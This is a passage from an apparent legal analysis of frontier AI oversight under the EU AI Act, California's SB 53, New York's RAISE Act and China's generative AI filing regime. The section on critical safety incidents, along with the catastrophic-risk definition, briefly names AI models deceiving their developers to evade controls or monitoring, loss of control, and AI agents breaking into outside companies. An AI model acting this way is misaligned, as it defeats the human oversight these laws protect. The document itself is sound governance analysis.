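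The Commission would have trouble defending a withdrawal without strong evidence. Like other EU institutions, it must act proportionately, and a court would ask why it hadn't tried something milder. Christoph describes the powers as escalating from documents to evaluations to measures. This is a sensible order, although the Act does not strictly require it.

The Act also uses requests to restrict models, but it gives national authorities firmer powers over AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the two provisions. If the operator of a dangerous AI system doesn't correct it in time, a national authority "shall take all appropriate provisional measures" to prohibit or restrict it. For a model, the Commission asks the provider to impose the prohibition or restriction, and may fine the provider if it fails to comply. The word "request" is misleading because the provider has no right to decline,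 but the Commission does depend on the provider to carry out the measure.

A provider might decide that a fine costs less than leaving the EU market. EU law usually addresses this with periodic penalty payments, which grow each day a company refuses to comply. Uuk noticed that Article 101 and the draft regulation mention such payments without setting out when the Commission may impose them or how high they may go. The final regulation has the same gap. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two EU laws on online platforms and large technology companies, do have explicit rules on these payments. The Commission could probably fine a provider again for a continued refusal, but it would have to repeat the procedure each time.

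### From preliminary findings to a fine

The Commission can use all these powers before it formally opens proceedings for a fine. It can fine a provider for refusing to comply with a request or measure, for refusing access, or for infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act. In the Lyon case, it could fine the laboratory for failing to assess or reduce the risk of biological misuse, even if the laboratory had cooperated fully with the investigation.

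According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the European Commission's implementing regulation, which sets out the procedure, entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers took effect. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding evidence in annexes. The Commission may extend the deadline at the provider's request if this won't harm the proceedings.

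The March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. Three weeks is still a short time to dispute how a model behaved in thousands of tests, especially if the laboratory wants to repeat them.

Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider may see the Commission's file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the whole file without redactions, if they agree not to share its contents with anyone, including the provider. These limits protect the commercial secrets of the Lyon company and of any rival laboratory that gave evidence. The Commission may withhold a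 document from these advisers in exceptional cases, and it does not give access to its internal documents.

After hearing the provider, the Commission can close the case or impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

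**Time limits.** The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued or recurred, from the day it stopped. Each investigative step, such as a new request for information, restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a laboratory hid a test result in September 2026 and the Commission first asked about it in 2030, the Commission could fine it until 2035. Once a decision becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine, and this period can also restart. CCIA Europe complained that the restarts would leave companies uncertain. But the five-year limit matches other EU laws, and a shorter one would reward companies that hid problems well.

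### Can the Commission order a change to training?

Evaluators might trace the Lyon problem to the model's training. Perhaps the laboratory had filtered dangerous biology papers out of earlier training data but included them in the update. The Commission would want the laboratory to remove the ability from the model rather than filter its answers, because users often find ways around such filters.

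The Commission can probably ask a developer to further train a model that is already on the EU market. Article 93 does not limit "mitigation measures" to any stage of a model's life, and further training can reduce a risk just as a filter can. The Commission would first have to complete an evaluation and show a serious concern at EU level. Its request would also be easier to defend legally if it specified the result and left the method to the developer, which knows its own model better and might find a less costly solution.

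It is much less clear that the Commission could stop a training run or dictate how a laboratory trains its next model. Article 93 mentions restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, which all concern its supply to others, but not pausing a training run, limiting its computing power or deleting the weights. The Commission could argue that its power to demand mitigation also applies to training, but it would first have to establish that the Act covers models in testing, which is disputed.

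The Commission can influence developers without issuing an order. A laboratory that expects the Commission to restrict its next model has good reason to change the training in advance, and because laboratories often sell the same model worldwide, the change may also benefit users outside the EU. This works only while the laboratory wants to sell that model in the EU. The laboratory could instead offer a weaker version there and leave its model unchanged elsewhere.

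If a provider has published a model's weights for anyone to download, the Commission can still ask it to stop distributing the model in the EU, and the provider can take down its own copy. But neither can delete the copies on thousands of other people's computers, so a recall would achieve very little.

### Doubts about interim measures

An evaluation and a dialogue could take months, and in the meantime people could use the model to plan an attack. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures by decision before it opens proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence points at first sight to an infringement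 (a prima facie finding).

Articles 88 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention interim measures for models. A Commission regulation that implements an Act can set out how to use the powers in that Act, but it cannot create new ones. CCIA Europe argued that the Act provides powers of this kind only for AI systems and that the Commission should delete the provision. The wording that *The Law of Stop* quotes supports this argument, because legislators explicitly provided for provisional measures where they wanted a regulator to take them, and they did not do so for models.

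The implementing regulation's stated legal basis, Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, also gives the Commission little support for ordering a model kept off the market. Article 92(6) lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) lets it set arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order to keep a model off the market is not an evaluation, and the Commission can issue one only before proceedings begin. The implementing regulation's recitals don't explain why it includes this power.

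Uuk strongly supported interim measures, because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it. Uuk also cited the EU's precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before a danger is fully proven. These are good reasons for legislators to create a power to impose interim measures, but they don't show that the Act already contains one.

The Commission's best defence is that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction or withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate", without proceedings or a finding of infringement. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* confirms that legislators intended such requests as a way to enforce providers' duties. On this view, an interim measure is only an urgent version of a request the Commission could already make, and the implementing regulation adds conditions that make it harder to use.

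This defence is plausible, but it makes the new power less useful. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the AI Act and for disobeying a measure "requested under Article 93", but it does not mention orders under an implementing regulation. If a laboratory ignored an order issued under Article 5(3) alone, the Commission might have no clear ground for a fine. A careful Commission would therefore also cite Article 93 in its decision, which would make the courts more likely to uphold the decision.

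CCIA Europe also complained that the provision gives companies no chance to respond before an order. According to the recital on Article 94, providers should have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation where they need them. These include a right to be heard, but an authority can act first and hear the company afterwards if the matter is too urgent for a prior hearing. The implementing regulation's failure to mention this right therefore seems less serious than its weak legal basis. The regulation also sets no end date for interim measures and no deadline for reviewing them, which is a bigger omission.

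The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings, although the danger may become obvious later, when evidence arrives. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, but the final regulation kept it. The limit could encourage the Commission to delay proceedings to keep the power.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Signing the Code of Practice gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets the Act's duties. By May 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Christoph, while Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed.

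The Commission has promised to give signatories of the Code "increased trust" and to focus its enforcement on whether they follow it. Companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and will have to explain their methods in more detail. If the laboratory in the Lyon case had signed, the AI Office could compare its biological tests with its commitments under the Code. Otherwise, the AI Office would first need to find out what method the laboratory used and then judge whether it satisfied the Act.

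Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission could still find that a provider had followed the Code but failed to reduce a serious risk. The Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 apply equally to signatories and other providers. Christoph suggested that the AI Office ask every signatory to show how it was meeting its commitments, so that the Office could find gaps before companies got used to them.

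The Commission can't fine a company just for breaking the Code either. It would have to show that the company had infringed the Act, and the company could argue that it had met the same duty in another way. California's law is stricter here, since a breach of the company's own framework is enough for a penalty.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made in the Code. This usually helps signatories, since it gives them evidence that they tried to comply, but Article 101 does not guarantee a lower fine. If a company signed the Code, ignored it and then told customers that its model was safe, the signature could help the Commission prove that the company knew what it should have done.

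## Published safety frameworks and state lawsuits in California and New York

In California, and in New York from 1 January 2027, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. State law sets the topics the framework must cover, and the developer decides what to promise on each.

### What a company must publish

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover. The company must describe how it identifies models that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies to them, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft and responds to incidents. The remaining topics are recognised standards, internal governance,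 the risks of internal use, and updates to the framework itself.

All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which both states define narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

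- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice therefore falls outside both laws, however much harm it does.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in a system card, the technical document that laboratories usually publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and details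 whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must normally explain what kind of information they removed and why.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Neither law lets the state reject the justification.

### A promised test that never took place

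Suppose a large frontier developer's framework promises that, before the release of any new frontier model, outside biologists will test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor then announces a strong model, and the developer rushes out its own without the test.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the Attorney General four grounds for seeking a penalty from a large frontier developer:

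- The company fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires, or the document doesn't comply with the law.
- It makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident as required.
- It fails to comply with its own framework.

The last ground fits this case best. The Attorney General would have to prove that the company met the computing-power and revenue thresholds for a large frontier developer, that its framework promised the test for this model, and that it released the model without the test. The transparency report might supply much of the evidence, since it must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If the company left the test out of the report, or used vague wording to hide that it was skipped, the state would probably need internal documents or a witness.

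The Attorney General would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt. Section 22757.15 doesn't mention intent either, so a developer that forgot the test would still break the law. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a fixed cap, and a court would presumably treat a deliberate omission as more severe.

Much would depend on the framework's wording. A court can apply a promise like "We will test every new model", but "We aim to test models where appropriate" would let the company argue that testing wasn't appropriate. The company could also argue that the release was only an update to a model it had already tested. It has to explain in its framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report, but it writes those criteria itself.

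A more troubling defence is that the company dropped the promise shortly before the release. Because it has 30 days to publish a material change, the old framework could still be on its website when the model came out. The Attorney General could reply that a company must comply with the framework it publishes, so an unpublished change is no defence. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could rewrite any promise it was about to break, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

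If the transparency report falsely claimed that outside biologists had tested the model, the Attorney General could also sue over the statement. SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and the company would need to meet both conditions. It might do so if its executives had relied on a convincing but forged laboratory report, but probably not if they had sincerely assumed that someone had done the test and never checked. The exception covers only the statement, so the company would still be liable for skipping the test.

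A customer, competitor or local prosecutor who discovered the missing test could give the evidence to the Attorney General but could not sue under section 22757.15.

New York's Attorney General will be able to sue on the same four grounds, according to the amended text from the New York State Senate. The text expressly rules out private lawsuits under the RAISE Act. Developers can still argue that someone else caused the harm from an incident, though this defence would help little in a case over a missing test, where the state doesn't have to prove harm.

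### Critical safety incidents

Both laws define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

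Only the last of these can happen without anyone suffering harm. If a criminal group stole a leading model's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, neither law appears to require a report. This is a serious gap, because the authorities could do the most good between the theft and the first attack.

The definition also fits poorly with the 2026 break-ins by AI agents at outside companies. Such a break-in counts only if it injures someone, causes catastrophic harm or involves deceiving the developer. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the governor had asked agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including such break-ins. Newsom evidently thought the existing definition didn't reliably cover them.

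The deadlines differ between the two states:

| Report | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
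| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| State's own annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's and can also start sooner. A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours, so a company that finds alarming evidence can't delay the deadline by spending a month deciding whether the event technically qualifies. In California, the company might argue that it hadn't "discovered" the incident until its investigation ended.

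The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a theft of model weights that threatens lives but hasn't yet caused a death still seems to fall outside it.

Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. The agencies must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the states' annual reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated incident data. The public may therefore learn that several incidents occurred in a year but not which developers were involved.

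California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it contains no such clause for the summaries. This could weaken enforcement, because the office that reads the summaries can't sue and the Attorney General may never see them. New York's office can share both summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

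In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggested that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. This would help them compare what a laboratory tells each state.

Both states can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would violate state law. In New York, any company that chose it would also have to send the state a copy of each federal report at the time of filing.

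### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a danger or a violation. An employee may be the only person outside management who can tell the state about a missing test. These protections also apply to smaller frontier developers, unlike the penalties in section 22757.15.

To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but does not list journalists.

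If the company fires a biosecurity specialist who told the Attorney General about the skipped test, and the specialist sues, the specialist must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the specialist anyway for legitimate reasons. The specialist can ask for a temporary injunction during the case, and an appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. If the specialist wins, the court can order the company to pay the specialist's legal fees.

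Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates on any investigation to the employee who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the employee has accused.

These rules protect only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed the skipped test would have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees in general when they report a violation of the law. That section would probably protect the engineer, because breaking the framework is illegal. The engineer's protection would be weaker if the company had released a dangerous model without ever promising the test.

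The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection is in some ways broader than SB 53's because it doesn't depend on the employee's job, but New York doesn't require an internal reporting channel as California does. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Attorney General Letitia James's office had publicised a portal for technology workers with information about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

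### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and is part of the department that regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, was previously head of compliance at an AI security company.

A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, and everyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only those who own at least 50 per cent, so many public companies would list no owners. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner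 if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

Ownership details can help the state find out who ultimately controls a laboratory and whom to hold responsible, but not whether its models are safe.

The department divides DIGIT's costs among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", though the statute doesn't specify whether the shares are based on revenue, computing power or something else. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such charge. If only a few companies qualify, each could pay a noticeable part of the office's budget, but this would still be a tiny expense for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

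DIGIT can impose penalties without going to court if a company fails to file a statement, files false information or doesn't pay its share, but it must first give notice and hold a hearing. The Attorney General has to sue over any other violation, including breaking its own safety framework (for example, by skipping a promised test), failing to report an incident or making a misleading statement about risk.

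New York Attorney General James created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also help investigators elsewhere in the office.

**Rulemaking.** DIGIT may add reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring developers to provide follow-up information after an incident and to send their frameworks directly to the office. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad and suggests that the department may seek a leading role in AI like the one it has had in cybersecurity for almost a decade.

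The description fits DIGIT's rulemaking better than its enforcement. DIGIT could probably require every company to disclose whether it had tested a model for help with biological weapons, and a company might run the test to avoid admitting that it hadn't. But a rule that required the test itself, or set a score a model had to achieve before release, would be much harder to defend in court, because the statute refers to reporting and publication. DIGIT's direct enforcement powers are limited to disclosure statements and fees.

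### Powers that neither law provides

Neither statute lets officials enter a company's premises or gives the state access to a model for testing, whether through an API or the weights. The company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it chooses them, and neither text clearly prevents it from stating that it uses none. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint its own experts.

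Neither law lets the state stop a dangerous release. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) describes a ban, in the bill that New York's legislators first passed, on deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment removed the ban. An earlier draft would also have required outside auditors, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

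New York's rule against developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement comes closest to a release ban. But a company can satisfy it by completing the form truthfully and paying its share of the costs. The RAISE Act sets no safety standard for accepting a statement and doesn't expressly allow DIGIT to refuse one on the grounds that the model is dangerous. DIGIT could charge a company that ignored the rule a modest daily penalty, but the act doesn't provide for an order to take the model offline.

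This makes timing a serious weakness. A state might not win its case over the skipped test until years after the model had reached millions of users, and neither act would let the court order the company to do the test.

### Consumer-protection law and injunctions

Other laws may partly fill these gaps, because both acts leave existing rights and remedies in place. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets the Attorney General seek an injunction. Violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. The Attorney General could therefore argue that releasing the model without the promised test violated SB 53, and ask a court to suspend the release until the company ran the test.

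The company would answer that legislators deliberately chose penalties for SB 53 and left out the injunctions that SB 1047 would have allowed. That history helps the company, but the act's wording favours the state because SB 53's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the Unfair Competition Law is decades older than SB 53. A court could reasonably accept the Attorney General's argument, although a judge might hesitate to take a widely used product offline over one missing test without evidence that the model was dangerous.

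In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The statute also covers a single course of conduct that affects more than one person. Because the model had many users, the Attorney General could argue that the statute applies even if the company skipped only one test.

A deception case would be simpler but might achieve less. If the company had falsely advertised that independent biologists had tested its model, either state could sue under ordinary consumer-protection law. The court could order the company to stop making the claim, but the company could comply by removing the claim from its website and continue selling the model.

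Under general law, both Attorneys General can also issue subpoenas when they investigate suspected violations. Once they have filed a lawsuit, they can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge might even let the state's experts examine the model. These powers largely make up for the missing inspection powers once the state has reason to suspect a company. They are much less useful for routine supervision, because an investigator needs some idea of what to look for, and a problem that the company has kept out of its reports may go unnoticed.

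Existing law is least useful when a company has kept all its promises. A company could publish a framework that never mentions biological tests, make no claims about them, and then release a model that can provide dangerous information about viruses. The Attorney General couldn't point to a violation of the framework or a false statement. California could still call the release "unfair", and either state might try to treat it as a public nuisance, but a court would have to decide how much testing was enough without any standard from the legislature. Few judges would want to block a release on that basis unless the danger was obvious.

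### Disclosure and the problem of weak frameworks

Supporters of the disclosure approach base their case on what laboratories were already doing. California's legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that some did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists SB 53's sponsors as Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

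The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows exactly which tests and safeguards work. If legislators had required a fixed list of tests in 2025, some would probably have been out of date within a year. A company can update its own framework much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Publication also lets researchers compare laboratories, and a company that wants to weaken a promise has to explain itself in public, whereas before these laws it could have dropped the promise quietly. Incident reports may in time give the state the evidence it needs to write better rules.

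Critics reply that this approach rewards weak promises. A developer that promises outside tests for every model and misses one has broken the law, while a developer that promises only to "consider" outside tests may comply without ever doing any. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a client to promise less, which is the opposite of what legislators wanted.

Companies face some limits on how little they can promise. A framework that omits one of the ten topics doesn't comply, and the Attorney General can sue. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" should make empty language riskier there, and DIGIT could strengthen that requirement with rules on what companies must disclose. Customers, investors and employees may also object to an obviously thin framework. But the critics are right about the main point, because a detailed description of weak safeguards would probably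 satisfy both laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should require developers to use safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The advocacy group also wants agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards. It criticises SB 53 for relying on legislators to update its definitions after an annual report from a state agency. This criticism applies less to New York because DIGIT can make rules.

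California's government has since moved towards the critics' position. In September 2026, Newsom ordered agencies to study outside evaluators, independent checks of companies' frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that the order did not itself require a shutoff. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, set out the resulting recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

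Newsom had also recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The recommendations go further and would make independent testing mandatory. If the state's standards included a biological-weapons test, a laboratory could no longer avoid it by leaving it out of its framework.

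The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on that legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In New York, Hochul has said only that the state could investigate safeguards such as a kill switch.

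## Filing before release in China

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot from the public until its answers satisfy them, a power that regulators in California and New York lack. They do this through a process called filing (*bei'an* in Chinese), a term that normally means handing in documents for the record. China has more than one kind of filing for AI, and only one gives officials this much control.

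### Three procedures with similar names

The oldest procedure is the algorithm filing, which regulators introduced in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended it to "deep synthesis", an earlier official category that largely overlaps with generative AI. The company enters its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a few other details in the central CAC's online system. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous author Bit Wise, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers and concludes that this filing was "largely a formality". One model may need two filings, as Baidu's ERNIE did, with one for its consumer app and website and another for the products Baidu sells to businesses.

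The generative AI service filing is much harder to complete, because officials test the model itself. It is also hard to find in the law, since Article 17 of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures requires only a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. Officials developed the tougher procedure in practice and ran it alongside the old one. A lawyer told Bit Wise that formal law might follow this practice. It had not done so by December 2026, although China's main economic planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on an AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

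Registration (*dengji*) is a lighter procedure for products that use a model someone else has already filed.

| Procedure | Typical product | Handled by | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | A video app's recommendations; also most generative models | Central CAC | Mostly paperwork |
| Generative AI service filing | A public chatbot on the company's own model | Provincial office, then central CAC | Documents and tests of the model |
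| Registration | An app that calls a filed model through an API | Local or provincial office | Lighter, since the model has already passed |

Whether a company needs a full filing or only registration depends mainly on who controls the model. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, advises that a company needs the full filing if it fine-tunes a model's weights or runs an open-source model itself. If it only adds its own instructions to a filed model, registration may be enough. A small developer therefore has a good reason to build on a large Chinese company's model without changing its weights.

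### One model's route to the public list

In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners describe a "dual filing" for products such as a chatbot that also searches the web and ranks the results. The search and ranking algorithms need the algorithm filing, and the chatbot needs the generative AI filing. Bit Wise found that most generative models also went through the algorithm filing, under the deep-synthesis rules, so a company offering such a chatbot on its own model would probably start by submitting both the chatbot and the search and ranking algorithms for the algorithm filing.

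The developer then has to assess its own model. The assessment is currently based on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and appears in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright.

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting anything from a website or another source, the company must examine a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use that source, and it has to repeat the check after collection. It must then filter all the data before training. An appendix to the standard describes how an assessor can verify the results:

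| What the assessor checks | Amount checked | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
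| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing the others by training its chatbot to refuse anything that sounds political. The questions the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so it has to discuss these acceptably. The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update weekly. It updates the question banks monthly.

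The company applies through the provincial office of the CAC after finishing its tests. Bit Wise lists five attachments: the self-assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

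Much about this stage is unclear. Some of the lawyers thought provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought the offices only forwarded the documents to Beijing. Some had heard that the CAC used outside agencies. No official document sets out what the testers ask. The lawyers' accounts date from 2024, when the procedure was changing from month to month, and parts of it have probably changed since.

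In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that individual guidance for applicants had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is still a noticeable delay for a laboratory that releases several models a year.

When the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product. The standard requires the company to have a procedure for reassessing the model after important changes, but the company does the reassessment itself. Article 17 also covers changes to existing filings, which seem to be rare on the public list. The CAC's latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), records 133 new services in September and October 2026 and a change to only one existing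 entry. Developers may be filing major new versions as separate services or upgrading their models without any new entry, but the totals don't show which.

### How many services have passed

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the generative AI filing and 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Well over half of each total came in 2025. By 30 June 2026 the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications on 31 October. Registrations have recently grown faster than filings, as one would expect if more companies were building products on a limited number of large models.

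A report on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website (2026) counted more than 1,500 large models released in China by the end of 2025, about twice the number of filed services. Many developers use their models for research or sell them to other businesses instead of offering public chatbots, so the gap doesn't measure how many models regulators rejected. An earlier count by the technology news outlet 36Kr, cited by Bit Wise, has the same limitation. It found 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer a service. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how often applicants give up.

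### Why a filing works as permission to launch

The legal text suggests that filing is simple registration. Article 24 of the 2022 rules requires a company to file within ten working days after it begins providing a service. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to those rules and sets no earlier deadline.

The CAC's April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, was stricter. Article 6 required companies to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a generative AI product to the public. The final version kept the assessment but dropped the word "before". Article 23 of the final measures separately requires providers to obtain any administrative permits needed under other laws, which suggests that the drafters did not regard the filing itself as a permit. China's Administrative Licensing Law also bars ministries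 from creating new licences through their own rules, which may be why the CAC kept the milder name "filing".

It would be reckless for the Hangzhou company to launch its chatbot before filing, even though the rules as written allow it. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled public services in enforcement sweeps, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. App stores also have to check a product's compliance before listing it. Even the lighter registration ends with the company receiving a number, which AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* translates as an "online launch number".

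Scholars have disagreed about whether this filing process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise, quoting both, found that officials tested public chatbots before launch and could keep them offline.

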